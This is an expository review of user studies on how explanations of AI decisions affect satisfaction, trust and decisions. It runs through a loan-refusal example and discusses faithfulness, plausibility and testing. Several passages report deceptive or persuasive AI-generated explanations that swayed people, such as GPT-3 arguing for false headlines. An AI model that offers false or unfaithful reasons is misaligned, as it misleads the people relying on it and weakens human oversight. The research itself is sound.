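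These results count against the idea that any explanation pleases people more than none, but the tasks were a weak test of it. A participant who sees that 70 was the best age for someone with a long life ahead can work out why. Nothing bad has happened to her, so she has little of the worry that Nietzsche thought drove people to accept the first explanation they met. An applicant who is refused without explanation has much more to wonder about.

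Results from other experiments are mixed. In *The Drawback of Insight* (2024), 225 people rated how much they agreed with an AI's labels for 60 pictures. Some saw only the label, and some saw an empty explanation such as "This is a trophy because it looks like a trophy". According to Shymanski and colleagues, the empty explanations strongly increased agreement. A fifth of the labels were wrong, so more agreement was not always better. Liu's *In AI We Trust?* compared the same kinds of explanation. Shymanski and colleagues report that the empty ones increased trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when they thought a machine had. They describe a similar pattern in a study of online moderation, where an empty reason for removing a comment made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI ones.

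This may be because giving a reason is partly a courtesy between people. Someone who says "because I have to make copies" acknowledges that she is asking for a favour, and people may not expect that from software. But empty explanations seemed to work with the diet app and the picture labels, which were also software, so the pattern is far from settled.

Even real explanations don't always please people more than no explanation. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues, 2022), two simulated robots played a board game, one explaining its moves and the other only announcing them. People found the explaining robot more lively and human-like, but no more competent, intelligent, likeable or safe. *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022) measured how far people moved towards an AI's advice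 after seeing it. Good predictions mattered most, followed by the presence of an explanation. The explanation's quality did not necessarily matter, though users of a poor AI were more sensitive to it.

People may look more closely at an explanation when they are disappointed. Penn State describes an experiment with a dating site that promised users five top matches. When the site delivered five, people trusted it without any explanation. When it delivered more, a simple explanation increased their trust, and when it delivered fewer, they needed a detailed one. If this holds for loans, an empty explanation would work least well on refused applicants, who are the most likely to ask for one.

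The empty explanations in the two Tulsa studies were also true. Filing at 70 was best for the person described, and the recommended chess move was the most advantageous. Shymanski and colleagues deliberately excluded false explanations, which they treated as a separate matter. Their results therefore apply to an empty explanation such as "application does not meet our lending criteria" but not to a false one such as "debt too high".

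### Explanations from the wrong week

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing false explanations, though with language models in place of people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged a forecasting model's predictions of how much electricity a household near Paris would use in a given week. They saw each prediction and the figures behind it, guessed which of four ranges its error fell into, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Sometimes they also saw a written explanation of the prediction, and sometimes one written for a different week's prediction.

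| Explanation | Correct guesses | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither kind of explanation made the judges reliably more accurate. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raised the judges' confidence, but the evidence for this is limited. The rise was statistically clear with the right explanation but fell just short of the usual threshold for significance with the mismatched one (p = 0.051), and both rises were small. The researchers call the mismatched explanations "placebic", but they were not empty in the sense used here. They gave definite reasons, but for a different week, and the judges had the correct figures in front of them and could have spotted the mismatch.

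In another part of the study, even accurate explanations of the model's calculations were worse than none. The researchers made the model's predictions unreliable by corrupting the past consumption figures, then asked the judges which predictions to rely on. The judges recognised 30% of the unreliable predictions without explanations, but only 15% with explanations of how the model had used the corrupted figures. The researchers suspect that fluent text would sway people more easily than it swayed the judges, but they did not test this on people.

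### Lenders who thought they understood

The illusion of explanatory depth, which Rozenblit and Keil found in people's understanding of zips and can openers, also affects people who use AI. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked people to imagine lending money through a website. A model predicted how likely each borrower was to default, and the participants tried to work out how it reached its predictions. In an online version, 107 people went through five stages and rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each.

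| Stage | Average rating of own understanding |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| After seeing explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 4.61 |
| After predicting what the model would do | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many predictions were right | 3.64 |

The explanations came from SHAP, a post-hoc method similar to LIME. They coloured each detail of a loan request according to how much it had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Having three or more dependants, for example, lowered one borrower's predicted risk by seven percentage points. People could see what had mattered in each case, but struggled to generalise. Some assumed that a detail always pushed the prediction in the same direction, as it would in a linear model, and called the model illogical when this didn't happen.

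On average, people got 2.66 of the eight test questions right, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. They lowered their ratings of their own understanding only after seeing their results, not after taking the test, and the new ratings were lower than those they gave before seeing any explanation. Another 40 people took part in a similar study over a video call with a researcher. They spent more than twice as long on the explanations, and nearly half of them lowered their ratings as soon as they had to write down how the model worked. People who put in more effort may therefore notice the gaps in their understanding sooner, although having a researcher present could also have made them more modest.

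People felt they understood the model fairly well after five minutes or less with its predictions and no explanations. Their rating of their understanding was already above the middle of the scale, and explanations raised it by only 0.42 points. Everyone saw the explanations before taking the test, so the study can't show how much of the overconfidence the explanations caused.

A lower rating also does not necessarily mean that a person understands less. Most of the novices in *Better Together?* (2024) rated their understanding of an AI system the same before and after seeing explanations of it, but when asked, they said their understanding had improved. They explained that they had learned how much there was to know and so had raised their standard for good understanding. Chromik and colleagues defined points on their scale in advance, which should have limited this effect, but some of the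 fall to 3.64 may still reflect higher standards.

Whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour seems to depend on the kind of explanation and the task. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites some studies in which saliency maps or lists of important features helped, and one in which most kinds of explanation made no difference.

### What predicts satisfaction

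If satisfaction doesn't reliably depend on learning, it must depend on something else. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*. They used 30 counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for the outcome to be different. In one, a 31-year-old woman who worked 20 hours a week would need a bachelor's degree to earn more than average. The researchers asked 206 people to rate how satisfying each explanation was and to rate it on seven other qualities, then excluded ten people who had not paid enough attention.

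The seven qualities accounted for about three quarters of the variation in satisfaction. The strongest predictors were feasibility, meaning whether a person could realistically make the change, and trust, meaning whether the rater believed the change would work. With the other ratings held constant, each extra point for either went with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction on a six-point scale. Completeness came next, at 0.17. Fairness added almost nothing after accounting for the other ratings, though explanations rated unfair also got low satisfaction scores.

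The same people gave all these ratings together, and most of the ratings were correlated. Raters who liked an explanation may have scored it higher on everything, so the figures don't show that making an explanation more feasible would make it more satisfying. The researchers also didn't measure faithfulness. The "trust" rating recorded whether people believed that a change would work, not whether it would. Completeness ratings have a similar weakness, because people tend to prefer explanations with more causes. Domnich and colleagues cite research by Zemla and others in which people did so even when some of the added causes were not real.

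With that caution in mind, suppose the applicant gives the false advice, "pay off your car", five points for feasibility and the true advice, "move to another postcode", two. If she is equally confident that each would get her the loan, and rates them the same on everything else, the figures suggest she would find the false advice about 1.1 points more satisfying.

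## Persuasive and false explanations of AI: what they do to decisions

An applicant who finds false advice more satisfying than true advice will probably act on it. But most experiments on false and persuasive explanations have studied people who use an AI's recommendation to judge something or someone else. At the lender, this person would be a loan officer who sees "refuse" on his screen with "debt too high" underneath, and can accept or overrule the recommendation.

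A false reason could harm the officer's work in three ways. He might refuse a sound borrower because the reason made a wrong recommendation convincing. Researchers call following a system's wrong advice over-reliance. He might also learn something false, such as that people with car loans seldom repay, and apply it when the software is down. Or he might come to trust the model more than its record justifies. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, if the recommendation is right, the officer makes no mistake today but may still learn a false rule.

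To show that a false explanation is worse than none, an experiment needs a group that gets the AI's advice without an explanation. Comparing people given false explanations with people who had no AI would mix up the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice. If the comparison group got correct explanations instead, the experiment would show only that correct explanations are better than false ones.

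### Screening health inventions

One experiment with such a group took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for start-ups with social aims. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a 2024 working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes how 228 people screened 48 entries to a health equity competition over about two months, with a timer set to two and a half minutes for each entry. Of the screeners, 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and the other 156 were mostly students. OpenAI's GPT-4 had already checked each entry against five criteria and recommended passing or rejecting it. Screeners regarded three of the criteria as objective, such as whether the inventors had a prototype, and the other two as matters of opinion, such as whether the entry was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

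Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no recommendation, a recommendation alone, or a recommendation with a written rationale. The screeners made 3,002 decisions in total. The table shows how often they agreed with GPT-4, including when they could not see its recommendation.

| Entries | No recommendation | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 73% | 75% |
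| GPT-4 recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-4 recommended rejecting | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

The recommendation had much more effect than the rationale. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry, screeners agreed about 22 percentage points more often when they saw the recommendation alone, and adding the rationale raised agreement by only about 5 more. When it recommended that an entry pass, the rationale made no difference. Rationales mattered most for rejections on matters of opinion, which screeners followed 12 points more often when given a rationale. The effects were much the same for experts and non-experts.

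### From an "advantage" to a "paradox"

The main outcome in the 2024 paper was whether a screener passed or rejected an entry, which doesn't show whether the decision was right. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary for business readers, nevertheless called the rationales "particularly effective" because people were more likely to follow them. The paper was more cautious, with a question mark at the end of its title and a warning that rationales could lead screeners to accept recommendations uncritically.

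The same team's *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) also considered the quality of the decisions. Both groups with AI did better than people working alone. The group given rationales followed GPT-4 more often than the group given bare recommendations, but did no better. Following GPT-4 more often, which had looked like an advantage, now looked like a loss of oversight.

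A newer version of the research is even less favourable. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reported in September that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. People given rationales were less likely to overrule GPT-4 when it was wrong, and they rejected more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* adds that the panel had four members and that people given rationales also let through fewer weak entries.

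In every version that measured quality, rationales did not improve on the recommendation alone. The 2025 paper found that people with rationales did better than people with no AI, but the newer version apparently did not. Since the evaluators and entries appear to be the same, the team may have changed how it judged or analysed quality.

The rationales also seem to have replaced one kind of mistake with another, and the two are not equally serious for MIT Solve. Outside judges review every entry that passes, so they can still catch a weak one, but they never see the entries that screeners reject.

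The experiment did not test whether the rationales were faithful to GPT-4's reasons. Lane and colleagues describe them as plausible narratives, not as insights into how the model worked. However, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before it produced the score that decided each recommendation, so the text could have influenced the score and was not purely an after-the-fact account. The experiment therefore shows the effects of persuasive explanations of unknown accuracy, not of explanations known to be false.

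In the 2024 paper, screeners who clicked around the page more were more likely to overrule GPT-4 when it recommended rejecting an entry on an objective criterion, especially if they had a rationale. A rationale might help by giving screeners something to check. If the reason given is that there is no prototype, a screener can look for one. The researchers call this early evidence, and people who already doubted GPT-4 may simply have clicked more.

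### Gentle and forceful persuasion

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more persuasive explanation does more harm. The 320 participants each made 20 judgements, either about whether a student would pass a course or about whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw some facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. A quarter of the participants got no explanation. The others read one that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

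People were about equally accurate in all four groups. Those who read neutral explanations followed the predictions significantly more often than those who read none. The persuasive style seemed to have a similar effect, though the evidence for it was weaker. The extremely persuasive style had less effect, perhaps because people found its exaggerations unconvincing. Plain wording, such as "debt too high", may therefore make an explanation more believable.

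People followed a mostly correct AI more often without becoming more accurate. This is possible because, when there are only two possible answers, each extra agreement with the AI adds a correct answer if the AI is right and removes one if it is wrong. Suppose the AI is right 70 times in 100. If people follow 3 more of its 70 right predictions and 3 more of its 30 wrong ones, their accuracy stays the same, but they have become less able to tell right predictions from wrong ones. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that the extra agreement was largely with wrong predictions.

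Persuasive explanations may also have made it harder for people to do better than the AI. In groups of 80, 24 people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI, as were 25 who read neutral explanations, compared with 18 and 19 in the two persuasive groups. A difference of that size could be due to chance. All the explanations supported the prediction GPT-4o had actually made, but the experiment did not test whether they gave its real reasons.

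### Arguments for false headlines

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which some of the explanations were deliberately false. The 589 participants each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each statement true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could revise their ratings. Some saw only the labels. Others also saw an explanation from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, which had completed the sentence "This is true because…" or "This is false because…" to match the label.

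The paper illustrates the danger with an invented headline claiming that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. An AI could defend it by giving the technical names of two real steps in making vaccines and saying that these steps release large amounts of greenhouse gas, though there is no evidence that they do.

Wrong labels alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in the false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by a further 0.72, about three tenths of the total shift in each case. This is the clearest evidence so far that a false explanation can be worse than none, because the comparison group saw the same wrong labels without explanations.

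Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest this may be because false claims are more novel or emotional. The rating scale may also contribute, since someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one.

People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were somewhat more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. But people believed a false headline 0.35 points less when its label did not follow from the explanation than when it did, a drop about as large as the average increase from explanations. For true headlines, whether the label followed from the explanation made no significant difference.

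These explanations gave reasons for thinking a headline was true or false, whereas "debt too high" is presented as an account of what a model did. They also came with wrong labels, and the researchers had picked the more coherent explanations. The experiment therefore shows how much harm a false argument can add to a wrong answer, but not what happens when the answer is right and only the reason is wrong.

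### A right answer with a wrong reason

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested that case. They asked 160 people to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. After a short test, each person classified 12 buildings. One group of 40 worked without AI, while three other groups of 40 received correct advice from GPT-4o, either alone, with a correct explanation or with an incorrect one. Everyone then classified six more buildings without help and described the three styles in their own words.

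The incorrect explanations pointed to features that were visible in the picture, but attributed them to the building's style when they belonged to another style. They therefore looked right to anyone who checked them against the picture. People could have found the mistake by opening an available page that described the styles correctly.

Incorrect explanations harmed people's later unaided work and their understanding of the styles, which Spitzer and colleagues call a misinformation effect. The comparison group matters more here than the size of the harm. A false explanation is worse than none if people who receive it do worse than people given advice alone. If they only do worse than people given correct explanations, they have just missed a chance to learn. The researchers describe a "notable decline" in people's ability to do the task alone, which suggests that the false explanations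 did damage beyond failing to teach.

Performance also suffered while people still had the AI's help. The advice was always right, so anyone who followed it would have made no mistakes. The incorrect explanations must therefore have led people to reject good advice, which is the opposite of over-reliance. Similarly, an officer who reads "debt too high" about an applicant with small debts might overrule a refusal that was sound for another reason.

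The refused applicant is in a similar position to the people given incorrect explanations. She received a real decision with a false reason, and what she learned from it will guide her next application, which corresponds to their unaided test.

Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) paired correct advice with misleading explanations in logic puzzles and found that the explanations influenced people, which they called an "XAI halo effect" (XAI means explainable AI). This doesn't show whether people would have done better with the advice alone. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a similar study in which incorrect explanations made people less accurate at identifying birds, with non-experts affected most. In *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), an experiment with 136 people, imperfect explanations also affected how much people relied on the AI and how well they did with it.

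*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* warns against inferring too much from joint performance. If people do worse with an AI that gives false reasons, they may have learned something false, or they may just have stopped trusting it. The experiment on buildings helps to separate these possibilities because it later tested people without the AI, when they had no advice to trust or distrust.

### What lyrics reveal about a Eurovision winner

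Trust is harder to study because what people say about it may not match what they do. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked 80 people to guess whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last. They then showed the participants predictions that supposedly came from an AI and let them change their answers. There was no AI, and the researchers had arranged for half the predictions to be wrong, so following them was no better than tossing a coin.

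Half the participants saw only the predictions, while the other half also read baseless explanations. The researchers had picked a line from each song at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to explain why. In one explanation, ChatGPT wrote that an Austrian song would win because a line about it being too late suggested perseverance. It also praised the singer's "emotive delivery", although the AI supposedly making the predictions had seen only the artist, country and lyrics.

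Nobody remarked that the explanations mentioned things the AI could not have known, and most of those who commented found the explanations at least somewhat plausible. Even so, seven of the 40 people with explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without. People with explanations were also more doubtful that the AI could pick the next Eurovision winner. Yet they scored higher on a trust questionnaire that ran from −2 to 2, with a median of −0.22 compared with −0.55 for people without explanations.

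If these differences are real, the baseless explanations raised the trust people reported without making them rely more on the AI. The explanations may even have helped some people, since five said that the reasons sounded plausible but that the AI had too little information to judge a song. But none of the differences was statistically significant, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. The group with explanations also happened to guess better before seeing any predictions (70% correct, compared with 63%), and so had less reason to switch.

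Other evidence on trust is mixed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* cites some studies in which even incorrect explanations increased trust and others in which nonsensical ones reduced it, as the senseless highlights on pictures of cats and dogs did. Marusich and colleagues cite research by Steyvers and others in which people who read language models' explanations tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The results probably differ partly because some explanations looked more plausible than others.

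### When explanations help people catch mistakes

Some explanations have helped people reject wrong advice. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments in which Ruth Cohen and colleagues found both benefit and harm. In one, 100 people chose the shape that completed a visual pattern. In another, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some participants saw an AI's answer with a language model's explanation, while others saw the answer with the AI's estimate of how likely it was to be right.

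| | Puzzles: explanation | Puzzles: probability | LSAT: explanation | LSAT: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was right | 84.2% | 75.8% | about 89% | about 55% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 16.2% | 37.5% | 47.5% | 35.0% |

The two approximate figures follow from the overall LSAT scores. The AI was right on 60% of the questions, and people with explanations scored 72.5% overall. On the 40% of questions the AI got wrong, they scored 47.5%, which contributes 19 points to the overall score. The remaining 53.5 points must come from the questions the AI got right, and 53.5 out of 60 is about 89%.

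On the puzzles, people with explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers but corrected fewer of its wrong ones. Which group does better overall therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If p is that proportion and the percentages in the table stay the same, the explanation gives a higher score when

0.842p + 0.162(1 − p) > 0.758p + 0.375(1 − p)

which means when p is above about 0.72. An explanation that makes people less critical can thus still improve their results if the AI is good enough, although they will miss more of the mistakes that remain.

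On the LSAT questions, the explanations helped in both situations. The group with explanations also corrected more mistakes than a group that saw only the AI's answers. This is the strongest evidence in favour of bad explanations over none, because an explanation of a wrong answer is necessarily an argument for something false. Apparently the argument was often weak enough for people to notice the mistake. Explanations by human experts helped less. People who saw them scored 55.5% overall, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the answers.

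SmarterArticles suggests that the difference comes from how easily people can check an explanation. Someone who reads that an LSAT argument confuses correlation with cause can go back to the passage and see whether it does. To check a verbal account of a visual pattern, people have to translate the words back into shapes, and many may not bother. In a smaller experiment with 27 people, the AI's answers raised accuracy on the puzzles from 37.0% to 49.8%, but confidence hardly changed. Adding explanations then made people more confident, while accuracy fell slightly to 48.8%.

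The suggestion is plausible, but the AI and the style of explanation also differed between the two tasks. Each group had only about 20 people, and the puzzle groups did not differ quite significantly in how often they corrected mistakes (p = .055). Cohen and colleagues first called their paper *The Persuasion Paradox*. In August 2026 they gave it a more neutral title and concluded that no single kind of support works everywhere. Lane and colleagues, whose results also depended on the task, had made the opposite change, from describing an advantage to describing a paradox.

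Experiments with mazes support the idea that checking matters. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) gave people an AI's answer to a maze, either alone or with the AI's path highlighted. On hard mazes, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance, and in an exploratory analysis it also made people more accurate. Checking a highlighted path takes much less effort than solving a hard maze. The researchers argue that people weigh whether checking is worth the effort, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easier.

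Checking also takes knowledge, which may be why experts sometimes do better. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes research on diagnosing skin conditions in which non-experts deferred to an AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. A *Nature Medicine* study reported by DHInsights (2026) gave doctors and laypeople several kinds of help with skin lesions, including a bare prediction and a prediction with a written explanation, and found that explanations might do more harm than good in some situations. At MIT Solve, by contrast, experts were no better protected than students, perhaps because nobody can look up whether an idea deserves a reviewer's time.

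A loan officer can check the explanation "debt too high" by looking at the applicant's debts. If they are small, he has a reason to question the refusal, which he would not have had if the model had output only "refuse". But if she owes a lot on her car, he will find nothing wrong with the explanation, even though the model refused her because of her postcode.

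## What an explanation of AI behaviour should be judged on

The explanation "debt too high" satisfied the applicant, would convince most loan officers and predicts most of the model's decisions, but it is false in her case. Whether a lender may use such explanations depends on which of these criteria matters most, and researchers, doctors and courts disagree about that.

### User satisfaction

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) discusses how to find out whether an explanation of an AI system works. A later version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), defines satisfaction as the extent to which users feel they understand the system well enough. After working with the system, users rate seven statements from 1 to 5. The statements cover whether users know from the explanation how the system works, and whether the explanation is satisfying, has enough detail,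 seems complete, tells them how to use the system, helps with their goals and shows them how accurate the system is.

The refused applicant could honestly agree with most of these statements. She thinks she knows how the lender decides, and paying off the car looks useful to her goal. The last statement is about the system's accuracy, and she can give only her opinion of that. Nothing in the scale would reveal that her reason was false.

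The case for asking users is that nobody can tell from the text alone whether an explanation will work. It depends on what the person already knows and what she wants to do. A printout of every number in the lender's model would be accurate and leave her none the wiser, and a low rating would show this at once. (For judging the text itself there is a separate yes-or-no checklist, which people other than the explanation's makers should fill in.)

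The main objection to the satisfaction scale, which *Measures for explainable AI* concedes, is that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is patchy or wrong. The scale was meant to be one of several measures. The others cover users' picture of how the system works, their curiosity, their trust, and how well they and the AI perform together. Researchers can also plant a mistake in an explanation to see whether users spot it, or ask users to predict what the system will do and say how sure they are. Developers who report only the satisfaction ratings are misusing the scale, because it can't show whether users understand the system.

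### Plausibility

Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing what a program's explanation highlights, say in a picture of a bee, with the parts that people marked as important. Jin and colleagues' *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that introduced new explanation methods. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, the most common of the review's 12 criteria.

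Plausibility, meaning how well an explanation matches what a person would have looked at, is the wrong standard for judging an explanation method. It appeals because people can quickly follow an explanation that matches what they know, and they expect good reasons to go with right answers. But suppose a program recognises bees by the flowers they sit on. An explanation that highlighted the flower and said so in a line of text would be easy to understand but would score badly for plausibility. A developer who chose the most plausible method would throw away the explanation that exposed the fault. Jin and colleagues compare an explanation method to a microscope, which should show what is there.

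They worry more about misleading explanations, their term for convincing explanations of wrong answers. Such an explanation can be perfectly faithful to the model. If developers make every explanation more convincing, that includes the explanations of wrong answers, and people will accept more wrong answers.

Jin and colleagues prove that this limits what a person and an AI can achieve together. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI is right about 80% of patients and a doctor about 70%. She accepts 90% of its advice, whether the advice is right or wrong, and otherwise decides for herself, still with 70% accuracy. Together they are right

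0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70% = 79%

of the time. This is a weighted average of 80% and 70%, so no rate of acceptance can lift it above 80%. Now suppose she accepts 90% of the right advice but only half of the wrong advice. She accepts right advice about 72 patients in 100, rejects the advice about 18, and gets 12.6 of those 18 right herself. The total is 84.6%, better than either could do alone.

Explanations can produce that improvement only if they are more convincing when the AI is right. In earlier work on two kinds of medical image, Jin and colleagues found no statistical difference in plausibility between explanations for right and wrong predictions. In another study, of 16 post-hoc methods applied to brain tumours, the correlation between plausibility and the quality of the prediction was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Jin and colleagues would therefore measure plausibility to check whether convincing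 explanations accompany good decisions, but would not treat it as a goal.

### Plates of food

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, examined two common shortcuts for evaluating explanations, user ratings and tests of how well people can predict the AI. Their simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food, and they made it wrong a quarter of the time. It explained its judgements either by showing four pictures of plates it treated as similar or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. Its mistakes were often visible in the explanation. In one case it had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

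In one experiment, 183 people saw 24 plates with the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 worked without the AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw its recommendations with explanations. This last group's explanations were pictures for half the plates and lists for the other half.

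| | Pictures | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who had to predict the AI preferred the pictures (62%), while people who had to make decisions preferred the lists (63%). A developer who relied on the first experiment would have concluded that the two kinds of explanation worked equally well and that users preferred pictures. If the developer had relied on the ratings from the second experiment instead, they would have chosen the lists, even though people caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people followed the recommendation without checking the lists because checking them took more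 effort.

A repeat of both experiments with nearly the same set-up gave the same main results. Another 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the pictures, as people in the prediction experiment had, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention to the explanations.

The ratings partly matched performance. People given explanations trusted the AI more than people given bare recommendations (3.56 against 3.17) and were also right more often (74% against 68%). But the ratings did not predict which kind of explanation would help people catch mistakes. Overall accuracy was about the same with both kinds, and 74% was no better than people would have scored by following the AI every time. All the explanations also reflected what the simulated AI had "seen", so the experiment did not test false ones.

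Later evidence is mixed. AIhub describes a study with professional fraud analysts in which the explanation methods LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter did not improve the analysts' decisions over the baseline. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), however, reports a new questionnaire on transparency, usability and how easily users could predict the system, and scores on it correlated with performance. In the pension experiment, too, people who were happier with their practice made smaller errors later. A questionnaire may therefore help predict which users will do well. But a developer choosing between two explanations needs to know which one leads to better decisions, and these correlations don't show that it is the one with the higher rating.

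### Better decisions

If ratings are a poor guide to decisions, researchers could measure only the decisions. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a statistics blog, calls explanations a means to an end and criticises researchers for testing them against criteria unrelated to the task. On this view, a false explanation that helps a doctor treat patients correctly is a good one. Arguments for false conclusions can help, as they did when people used an AI's explanations to catch its mistakes on law school questions.

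Judging an explanation by the decisions it leads to measures what people ultimately care about, but this standard has three weaknesses. First, a result holds only for the conditions of the test. The acid theory of scurvy led to good decisions until the navy switched from lemons to limes, and the navy could not have predicted the failure from its record with lemons. Second, somebody has to choose whose decisions count. A lender might call an explanation successful because fewer applicants complained, even though some who didn't complain had good grounds to. Third, often nobody knows which decisions were right. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid the loan.

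### Faithfulness as a minimum

Another view is that an explanation has to be faithful enough before its other qualities count. Suppose one explanation scores 9 out of 10 for satisfaction and 2 for faithfulness, and another scores 5 for both. The first has the higher average, 5.5 to 5, but a developer who requires at least 4 for faithfulness would reject it.

The best reason for treating satisfaction and faithfulness differently is that users can tell when an explanation is unsatisfying and ask for a better one, but they usually can't tell when it is unfaithful. Jin and colleagues note that people assume an explanation reflects the real decision process unless they learn otherwise.

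It is hard to set a minimum for faithfulness because tests of it disagree and no short account of a large model can be complete. A strict minimum would leave developers without the simplified explanations that help them find faults. A loose one, such as 90% agreement with the model, would accept the explanation "debt too high".

It seems better to base the minimum for faithfulness on what the receiver will do with the explanation. A lender that refuses an applicant should name a factor that could change the decision if it were different, and should include the factors that mattered most. For the applicant with two accounts, "too few accounts" meets this minimum and "debt too high" does not, even though the straight line behind "too few accounts" is badly wrong elsewhere. But faithfulness is not enough, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer can still persuade people to accept that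 answer. Researchers would still have to find out which of the explanations that meet the minimum leads to better decisions.

### Testing instead of explaining

Some critics would give up post-hoc explanations altogether, at least for individual decisions. In "Beware explanations from AI in health care" (*Science*, 2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued that such explanations give doctors a false sense of understanding. They wanted regulators to check how well a system works when its intended users operate it, and to require clinical trials where the risk calls for them. Medicine already judges drugs by whether they work. As the philosopher Alex London has pointed out, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked.

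Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a similar case the same year in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Their example was a heat map on a chest X-ray from a patient with suspected pneumonia. The map shows the doctor which area of the image affected the model's output, but not which feature in that area did. It may have been cloudiness in the lung, the edge of the heart, or some texture from the X-ray machine. The doctor is likely to assume that it was whatever she would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommended thorough testing of the model instead, though they thought explanation methods could still help developers and auditors.

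Rudin instead recommends using models simple enough to read, so that the calculation itself is the explanation. One of her examples uses three short rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use and whose workings are secret. Simple models like this do well on tables of facts about people, such as loan applications, but are of little use for reading X-rays or writing text.

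A well-known medical case supports Rudin and shows a problem with relying on testing alone. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could send the others home. One model, a set of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. Further tests on the same records would have confirmed the rule. The researchers caught the mistake because they could read the rule, and they worried that the more accurate neural network, which they could not read, had learned the same thing. A trial in which the model decided who went home would also have revealed the mistake, but by harming patients.

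Post-hoc methods can also be useful. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee tested networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays and found that the networks did much worse on images from other hospitals. Maps of what the networks relied on often highlighted things like the lettering at the edge of the image, which gave the researchers a possible cause to investigate.

A trial can show that a model works well on average, which a hospital or a lender needs to know before using it, but it doesn't show why the model refused a particular applicant. A lender that had proved its model predicts repayment very well could still owe the applicant that explanation.

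### Whether the defence of confabulation carries over

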